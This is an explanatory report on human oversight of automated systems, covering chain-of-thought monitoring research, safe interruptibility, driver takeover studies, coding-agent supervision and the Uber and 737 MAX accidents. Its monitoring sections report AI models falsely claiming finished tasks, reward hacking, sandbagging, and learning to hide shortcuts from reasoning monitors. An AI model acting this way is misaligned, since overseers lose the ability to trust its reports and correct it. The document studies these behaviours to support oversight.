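OpenAI found most leading models fairly easy to monitor. Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. However, all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have favoured OpenAI's models in the comparison with other companies'.

The results were worse when models had little to work out. In one group of tasks, a tool fails or information is missing, and some models falsely report that they have finished. Guan and colleagues found cases in which the reasoning contained no sign of the lie. Such a lie takes no effort to plan, so the model doesn't need to write about it.

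The researchers checked that their tests would detect a loss of monitorability by rewarding a small model for uninformative reasoning, and its score fell sharply. They then penalised another model for mentioning three topics. Its score fell noticeably in only one of the 13 evaluations, so a developer with fewer tests could easily have missed the change.

OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. A developer could run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. The smaller model would perform almost as well and be easier to monitor, but would need more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". Its size is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them did not fit the trend.

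The researchers followed two large reinforcement learning runs, for the models o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, the average score rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a large dip midway through the second run. These changes mostly matched changes in the length of the reasoning.

One test, which gave models a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose, seemed to show a steep decline late in training. Guan and colleagues later traced it to chance. The model had almost stopped giving wrong answers on purpose, so the test mostly scored the monitor on ordinary mistakes. They now use some runs to select questions on which the model's behaviour clearly changes, and separate runs to calculate the score.

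### The choice of training problems

Two runs at one company cannot show which parts of reinforcement learning matter. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) varied these parts for two small open models and measured the results with OpenAI's score. They trained some models on a single kind of problem and others on a mixture. Instruction-following problems require an answer that meets conditions a program can check, such as a maximum length.

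| Training problems | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Maths, code, science and instruction-following | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Maths, code and science | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat overstated, because each is the best of several noisy measurements. But the choice of data clearly mattered, and a developer could add instruction-following problems late in training. When Xiong and colleagues did this with the larger of their two models, the best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Better task performance did not reliably go with better monitorability. Training on hard maths problems gave an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones, perhaps because the model rarely solved the hard problems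 and so had few successes to learn from.

The average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29 when the limit on response length during training rose from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned. A higher limit during training may teach a small model to ramble.

A more serious doubt about the scores is that the highest-scoring models' answers tended to draw more on the prompt and less on the reasoning. Most of the tests put a hint in the prompt, so a model could score well by mentioning the hint even if its reasoning had little effect on its answer. As a check, the researchers altered the end of the reasoning and measured whether the answer changed to match. The results mostly agreed with the monitorability score for the larger model, but agreement varied by subject for the smaller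 one.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning by mistake

Developers usually try not to grade a model on what it writes in its reasoning, but *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that did so by accident. Google had set a penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that get a good grade without doing the task properly, such as code that simply returns the answers the tests expect. The penalty was also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

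*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small training run that was "not part of any production model". Over the course of training, hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

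A developer who counted only words like "hack" would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 per cent as the features associated with them, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On this estimate, the model's wording changed much more than its openness about its shortcuts, and a monitor that searched for those words would have missed many shortcuts that a careful reader could still find.

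Under the penalty, the model could improve its grade either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Google had some evidence that the penalty caused the change, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning. These were only two small runs, so the same mistake could have a larger or smaller effect on a full-sized model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

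Google's mistake was probably not unique. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leakage of the reasoning into the grading as a known threat, and cites separate work on it by Carroll and colleagues (2026). Even when developers don't grade the reasoning, training the answers to look good may change it, because the same network writes both. Korbak and colleagues add that if developers read the reasoning to find shortcuts and then block them, after several training runs they may be left with the shortcuts that the reasoning did not reveal.

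### Models that need to write less

A model may gradually need its reasoning less, even if developers never grade that reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

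Some observers suspected that Astra has a looped architecture, in which each token passes through the same layers several times. This allows more calculation before the model writes anything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested small open models of this kind, including one with 1.4 billion parameters that normally uses four loops. The researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt and told the model not to mention it. When they doubled the number of loops to eight, the share of answers influenced by the suggestion that the monitor caught, relative to the minimum expected, fell from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic problems, from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent on science and from 54.4 to 43.6 per cent on engineering.

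The other five tasks showed no consistent decline, and neither shorter reasoning nor worse performance explained the drops. The researchers also compared a different looped model with six ordinary ones of similar size or depth. When the models were not told to conceal the suggestion, the looped model averaged 81 per cent and the others between 67 and 77. Looping alone therefore doesn't seem to make a model hard to monitor, though more loops can make monitoring harder on some tasks. This measure ignores false alarms, so the figures are not comparable with OpenAI's scores.

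A broader OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It assessed monitorability indirectly, by testing how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning.

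The finding about silent problem-solving is the more worrying of the two, because written reasoning is informative when models need it to solve problems, and models that can solve them silently need it less. This ability also comes from better pretraining, which developers are unlikely to give up. The evidence on control is less consistent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that, in two families of open models, control over the reasoning fell as post-training increased. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which compared 12 models, found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on which tests the researchers used. In other experiments, some models could avoid oversight to a degree, especially when instructed to.

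### Training for monitorability

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse such losses by adding a stage of training that rewards reasoning for making the model's output easier to predict. The model makes several attempts at each prompt. The training program then compares an output's probability given its own reasoning with its average probability given the reasoning from all the attempts. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, adjusted for the length of the output.

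Suppose the model makes four attempts, and the output of one has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward before the length adjustment is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help a reader predict the output. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing what it does after a given piece of reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one.

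The researchers first trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly, as companies do to save money. Another model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. On science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56 per cent of that loss and kept 80 per cent of the savings in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24 per cent of the loss. The original loss was small, so the recovery mainly shows that brevity and readability are partly compatible.

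A second test involved a small coding model that cheated in 86 per cent of its solutions and almost never revealed this in its reasoning. After the new training, it cheated in 27 per cent. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4 to 37.4 per cent, so the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. False alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Together, these changes raised the result on OpenAI's score from about 0.01 to 0.36. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised the share caught to only 3.9 per cent.

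These results show that a loss of monitorability is not always permanent, and that developers could aim for readable reasoning instead of hoping to preserve it. They don't yet show that developers could repair a model like GPT-6 Astra. Anwar and colleagues worked with open models, mostly on single questions rather than long tasks with many actions, and they say the gains still need testing against further training and deliberate evasion. Their method may also be less dependable for models that can do without written reasoning, because such a model could learn to write more openly but wouldn't need to continue in order to do the task.

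OpenAI's experiments suggest a simpler measure that needs no retraining. After the model has finished, the developer asks it a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint, and gives the monitor the reasoning the model writes before answering. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. Giving the monitor only the answer helped less. The office agent's owner could use this method to investigate a suspicious week of declined meetings, but not to prevent it.

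### Learning from being stopped

Training can also affect intervention, because a system that keeps learning during use may learn from being stopped. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for a delivery by a short route over a forklift crossing and 7 points for a delivery by a longer route. At half of its crossings, a forklift approaches and a supervisor stops the robot and makes it turn back. The robot earns nothing for those trips.

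Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how such stops distort learning. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite the stops, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it. Whether it does depends on the learning rule. Two common rules both estimate the value of an action from what can happen next, but they treat a forced action differently:

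- Sarsa uses the value of the action that the robot actually takes next, including one that a human forces on it. Driving on at the crossing is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0, so the short route appears to be worth (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5. The robot learns to take the long route.
- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, whatever the robot actually does. The short route therefore appears to be worth 10, and the robot keeps choosing it.

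The Sarsa robot has learned that approaching the crossing earns few points, not that forklifts are dangerous, so it might keep taking the long route after the company builds a bridge for the forklifts. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses the action the robot would have chosen on its own instead of the forced one.

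How the engineers record a halted run matters as much as the formula. If the software records it as "drove on, earned nothing", Q-learning will also value driving on at 5, so the engineers have to record that the robot turned back. Similarly, if an office agent's developers count every task that a human stopped as a failure, they will train it towards actions that people don't stop, whether or not people would approve of them.

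Safe interruptibility also has disadvantages. Since the Q-learning robot doesn't learn from the stops, it will keep driving up to the crossing, and the supervisor will have to keep halting it. It also experiences only the crossings that end well, so it may overestimate how safe it is to drive on. To make the robot avoid forklifts, the team has to build that into the points or the rules.

The proof also requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so the supervisor must sometimes let it continue. The team could allow this for a robot facing a forklift only in a simulator.

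## Experiments on operators and developers

A supervisor who wants to stop a warehouse robot before it meets a forklift has to notice the forklift, understand that the robot won't wait for it, have a control that halts the robot, and have enough time to use it. When her office agent turns down a meeting next week, the head of the research group has plenty of time to correct it with one email, but she may never notice the refusal. A driver whose car suddenly hands back control on a motorway notices at once and has a wheel and brakes, but has only seconds to work out what is wrong. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) distinguishes the ability to operate the controls from meaningful control, which a driver may lack in an emergency even if the manufacturer and the law expect it of her.

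### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Writing mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make human intervention harder just as it becomes more important. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who therefore get the hardest cases, with less practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong.

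An operator who has to respond to an alarm immediately has no time to get a sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

Watching for faults is also hard. Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm helps, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Calvert and colleagues report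 a similar pattern among operators of systems that automatically hold a ship in position, who described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic".

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by a few experiments, and she could not say how large these effects would be in any particular system. But she proposes remedies that are specific enough to use. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automation should fail obviously instead of hiding a fault by compensating for it until nobody can correct it. If a failure can become dangerous within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. She adds that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

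Designers may take this as another reason to remove the operator. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that designers too often treat variation in how people work as a liability. It argues that few procedures or automated systems would work if people did not adapt to circumstances. For example, a remote assistant is useful when a robot stops because of a carnival, since the assistant can recognise the cause without a written procedure.

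### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have tested these problems most thoroughly with cars that drive themselves under some conditions and alert the driver to take over when they reach a limit. In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator does another task, such as typing a message, until an alarm sounds because a crash is blocking the lane. Takeover time runs from the alarm, or from the event itself if there is no alarm, until the volunteer brakes, steers or presses a button.

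Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had little reason to hurry. Comparisons within individual studies give a better idea of what affects the time:

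| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More warning time | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else without holding it, compared with no other task | +0.29 s |
| A request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
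| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers with more warning took longer to take control because they had time to check their mirrors or adjust their seats first. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat a short takeover time as a goal in itself. The researchers found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because takeover time depends partly on how urgently drivers think they need to act.

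The effect of practice is more worrying. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. Many of the averages therefore include people who had just practised. A driver who has not had to take over for six months will probably be slower, as Bainbridge's argument implies.

### Distance and warning time

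At 120 km/h, a car travels 33.3 metres a second, so it covers about 91 metres in the average takeover time. Holding a phone adds 44 metres. If the car warns its driver 7 seconds before it would hit a stationary lorry, the lorry is 233 metres away. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 69 metres to stop (33.3² ÷ (2 × 8)). That leaves 164 metres, so the driver has to start braking within 4.9 seconds (164 ÷ 33.3).

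A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds has about two seconds to spare. One who takes 6 seconds has 33 metres left and hits the lorry at about 87 km/h, even if she brakes as hard as possible. She could steer round it instead, but would first have to check whether the next lane is free.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how early to warn drivers, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail, with some drivers needing much longer than average. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies also leave out people who never respond, so the reported averages are too low.

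Experiments often give drivers a 7-second warning, but some of the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed found this too short for drivers to understand the situation. Recommended warning times ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, they left drivers about 6 seconds after taking over, more than twice as long as the takeover took. Drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm because they see no danger. One study found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

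Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its current driver will need to take over, for example from where she is looking and whether her hands are free, and then add a margin. This could work well when the car can identify its limit in advance, such as the end of a mapped motorway. It wouldn't help if the car failed to detect the lorry, because the car wouldn't give a warning.

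The evidence for any particular warning time is also weaker than these figures suggest. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combined 51 experiments and found only weak evidence that shorter warnings made takeovers worse. It found clearer evidence that doing other activities made them worse, especially activities with similar demands to driving, such as reading, which also requires the driver's eyes.

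### Fast responses and good ones

In *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. Shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Responding quickly may not cause crashes, since an emergency makes drivers respond faster and also makes a crash more likely. Even so, a company can't demonstrate safety with response times alone. It also needs to measure how close drivers came to a collision and how well they controlled the car after taking over.

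The reviews disagree about how urgency and traffic affect takeover times. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly in traffic, while Sekadakis and Yannis associated urgent requests with longer times and heavy traffic with shorter ones. Such results depend on which studies the reviewers include and how they define urgency, so a developer would be unwise to use either review to adjust for traffic without testing the adjustment in the car being developed.

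Simulators add more uncertainty, partly because people in them know that they can't get hurt. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Zhang and colleagues think that the direction of an effect may carry over to the road even if the number of seconds does not. They found no significant effect of simulator realism, but Liang and colleagues report that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Participants are also often few and young. One experiment in the AAA Foundation's *Measuring and predicting drivers takeover readiness and supporting takeover transitions* had 32 participants with an average age of 26. A single session also can't reproduce the effect of months of uneventful commuting on a driver's attention.

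These limits matter for safety cases because car engineers have long relied on the driver as a main protection against hazards. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, argues that automation undermines this approach. If a safety case assumes that the driver will take over within 5 seconds, the team needs to know how many drivers take longer and what the car does if nobody responds. An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in a simulator is not enough evidence for that assumption.

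### Alerts, displays and explanations

Alerts that drivers can hear or feel work better than lights alone, probably because a driver looking at her phone may miss a light. More detailed information has had much less effect. Weaver and DeLucia found that the kinds of information researchers had given drivers during a takeover made no difference to their performance. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts indicating where the hazard is had almost no effect on takeover time, although they might still help a driver choose the right response.

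A display's position may matter more than its content. Sekadakis and Yannis found that head-up displays, which show information in the driver's line of sight, were associated with takeover times about 15 per cent shorter. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) tested different warning times and display positions in two user studies, and recommended head-up displays and longer warnings when there is no immediate hazard. These results concern takeovers, so they don't show whether a display helps drivers predict what the car will do in ordinary traffic.

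Drivers may have too little time to use an explanation during a takeover. People who supervise software agents usually have more time, and their tools often explain each action, so programming is a useful test of whether explanations help when people don't have to react within seconds.

### Supervising a coding agent

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. They randomly assigned each student either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent edited the files directly, showed its proposed changes, which students could accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The chatbot gave only short, general examples, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

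Students then answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only short extracts of it. Some questions tested whether they remembered what the code contained, and others tested whether they knew what a piece of code was for or what would happen if someone changed it. The second kind tests something close to predictability, since a person who can't say what a change would do can't forecast the program's behaviour very well.

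Agent users finished the original task faster and more accurately but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, which is usually considered a large difference. All the students then had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users' better starting code gave them an advantage, but their weaker understanding largely cancelled it out.

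Seeing and approving each change was not enough to make students understand it. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 77.7 per cent on the questions, which was below the chatbot group's average. The six who at some point let changes through automatically averaged 61.5 per cent, but both groups were small, and the students who reviewed file by file also knew more about web programming beforehand.

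Explanations did not reliably help either. The six students who asked the agent to explain code averaged 63.5 per cent, about the same as students who simply copied the task's requirements into their prompts. Students whose code had a higher proportion of explanatory comments understood it less well, although some praised the comments for making it easier to add features. One said the comments showed where to make changes, but that everything was much harder to understand without having fully reviewed the code. A good explanation can therefore help someone finish a job without enabling them to judge the whole program. These comparisons are exploratory, and students who asked for explanations may have done so because they were already confused.

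The experiment also showed that finished work can hide a lack of skill. In the chatbot group, students with more background knowledge wrote more accurate code, but in the agent group nearly everyone did well on the original task, whatever they knew. A manager who looked only at the finished website couldn't have told which students could find a fault in it.

Balepur and colleagues do not report how many of the agent's errors students caught, so we can't tell from the results how often a supervisor would miss a dangerous one. A student could notice a broken button by clicking on it, without understanding any code, but a fault that appears only when two customers order at the same moment would be much harder to find this way. The students also worked on a small game for course credit, using GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than current models, and they could not use their own tools or working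 methods. Professionals who have maintained a system for years might review changes more carefully, or they might trust a familiar agent more and review less.

### What developers learn when AI writes the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested developers who had to learn something new to do a task. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half could ask an AI assistant that had access to their code and could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

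The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. It was not significantly faster on average. However, everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 people in the other group ran out of time. The gap in scores was largest in debugging, which means finding and diagnosing errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI encountered more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

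Anthropic, the company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Scores were lower with AI at every level of experience. The researchers checked screen recordings to make sure the comparison group did not use AI. In an early pilot without recordings, 35 per cent of people told to work without AI used it anyway.

Shen and Tamkin also grouped the AI users by how they worked:

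| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

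People who asked about concepts or explanations scored much higher, which seems to contradict the results from the coding agent. But the groups in both studies are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked such questions may have been more curious or already better at programming. The last row covers only two people, too few to conclude that a team could reach 86 per cent by adopting their method.

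A 35-minute task can't show whether the gap would close after a few weeks of ordinary work. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), Jošt and colleagues followed 32 undergraduates for ten weeks as they learned React, a tool for building web pages. Students who relied more on AI acquired less skill, but this could be partly because weaker students relied on it more. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a review of 58 studies of programming education. About two-thirds of those studies reported that over-reliance on AI led to superficial learning.

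Not every trial has found a loss of skill. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) lists a 2023 randomised trial in which a code generator helped 10- to 17-year-olds complete tasks without harming their later work by hand. The effect depends on the tool and the task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure whether people gain skills but not how common this is across a workforce, while usage data cover many more people but don't record what they have learned.

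### What this means for a team that repairs its own system

Suppose an agent rewrites the code that sends the pavement robot's stop command, and a developer approves it after the tests pass. Three months later, a robot stops halfway over a crossing. The team has a complete record of the change and who approved it, but the developer can't explain why the code waits for a second sensor reading. The team may therefore take much longer to find the fault, and the robots may have to stay off the road until it does.

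The team could ask an AI tool to find the fault, and current models would often succeed. This is the best objection to worrying about developers' understanding, especially since Balepur's and Shen's experiments used older models. But someone still has to decide whether the proposed repair is safe and whether the robots can go back into service. The tracing condition for meaningful human control also requires at least one responsible person to understand what the system can do. Better tools could make that understanding harder to gain, since developers who rarely encounter errors get little practice at diagnosing them. Engineers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) already report that with AI they less often use a debugger or break large problems into smaller parts.

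A team can keep this ability without writing every line by hand. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that developers could understand code they had not written if it followed conventions they knew. It recommends that tools mark the parts of a change that depart from those conventions, so reviewers can concentrate on them. This works only if the rest of the code follows the conventions, which the tool also has to check.

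Before the developer approves a change to the stop command, the team could also ask her to predict what the robot will do if the sensor reading arrives late or not at all. They could then run both cases and compare the results with her prediction. Occasionally, they could put a known fault into a test copy of the software and measure how long someone other than the original developer takes to find it without AI. Nobody has shown that these exercises prevent accidents, but the team would find out whether it can still repair a robot before one stops in the road.

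## Accident investigations

Accident investigators can sometimes find out why a company relied on a person to take over from a machine, because they obtain recordings, design documents and interviews that outsiders rarely see. Experiments can measure how quickly people take over, but not the company's reasons for relying on them.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona, at about 70 km/h. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

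| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
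| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The safety driver turns the wheel |
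| 0 | – | Impact at 63 km/h |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A few of those positions together would have shown that she was moving across the road. The engineers had also not planned for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a path only for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

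Other people at Uber knew about this hazard. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing the road like this, and its training course prepared them for it.

When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms. The software did not alert the safety driver when the delay began. After the delay, it could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm, slowed the car gradually and left any further action to the driver.

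The delay only partly explains the outcome. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. Reaching the maximum of 7 m/s² would therefore have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman at that point. If it had started braking immediately within the same limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h. With the faster increase in braking that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h.

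The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors. But when a British research centre tested the same model on a track with a dummy, the car either avoided it or slowed down considerably. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radars' frequency and kept Volvo's system on, so the conflict had been solvable.

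That left the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond. The average takeover time in experiments, 2.72 seconds, falls within that range, so some attentive drivers might also have braked too late. But an attentive driver would probably have had about a second longer than NTSB estimates. The estimate seems to subtract the full 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop, although a braking car covers only about half the distance in that time that it would at constant speed.

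Uber had made the driver's job harder in autumn 2017 by replacing crews of two with one person and a tablet so that it could run more cars. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely checked the footage. In the checks it did make over ten months, it found 18 drivers who had broken its rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched recordings of this driver.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of precautions against complacency as contributing factors. This ranking is debatable, because the NTSB also concluded in the same report that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. Uber could therefore have predicted a distracted driver more easily than almost anything else in the accident.

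Investigators were able to use the records to correct the driver's account. She told them she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no activity, and the streaming service's records showed a programme playing. Even so, a slight delay in communication between the car's systems left it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before she took the wheel.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

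Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner involved much simpler software. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS followed fixed rules, so machine learning did not make it hard to understand. It was also too simple to count as autonomous by Sifakis and Harel's definition, but it acted without a command from the pilots, who had to work out what was happening and stop it.

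Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The company wanted the MAX to feel so much like earlier 737s that pilots of those aircraft would need no simulator training. The MAX had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the flight from its data and voice recorders. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall. Warnings about speed and altitude followed. Nearly two minutes after take-off, the crew finished retracting the flaps, and MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds.

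The crew then extended the flaps again. This disabled MCAS, which worked only with the flaps up, but nobody had told them that MCAS existed. About two and a half minutes later, they retracted the flaps, and MCAS activated 17 times in just over four minutes. Each time, the crew tilted the stabiliser back with a switch on the control column. Eventually the captain handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little and ended up pulling on the column with a force of 46 kilograms, well above the 34 that regulations allow, while the aircraft continued to descend. According to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

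The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two cut-out switches. A different crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before, with the same faulty sensor, but only after 12 activations and 3 minutes 40 seconds. Boeing had followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in assuming that pilots would respond correctly within 3 seconds. The captain of flight 610 responded to the first activation within 2 seconds by pulling back on the column. This normally interrupts automatic nose-down movements of the stabiliser, but Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was active.

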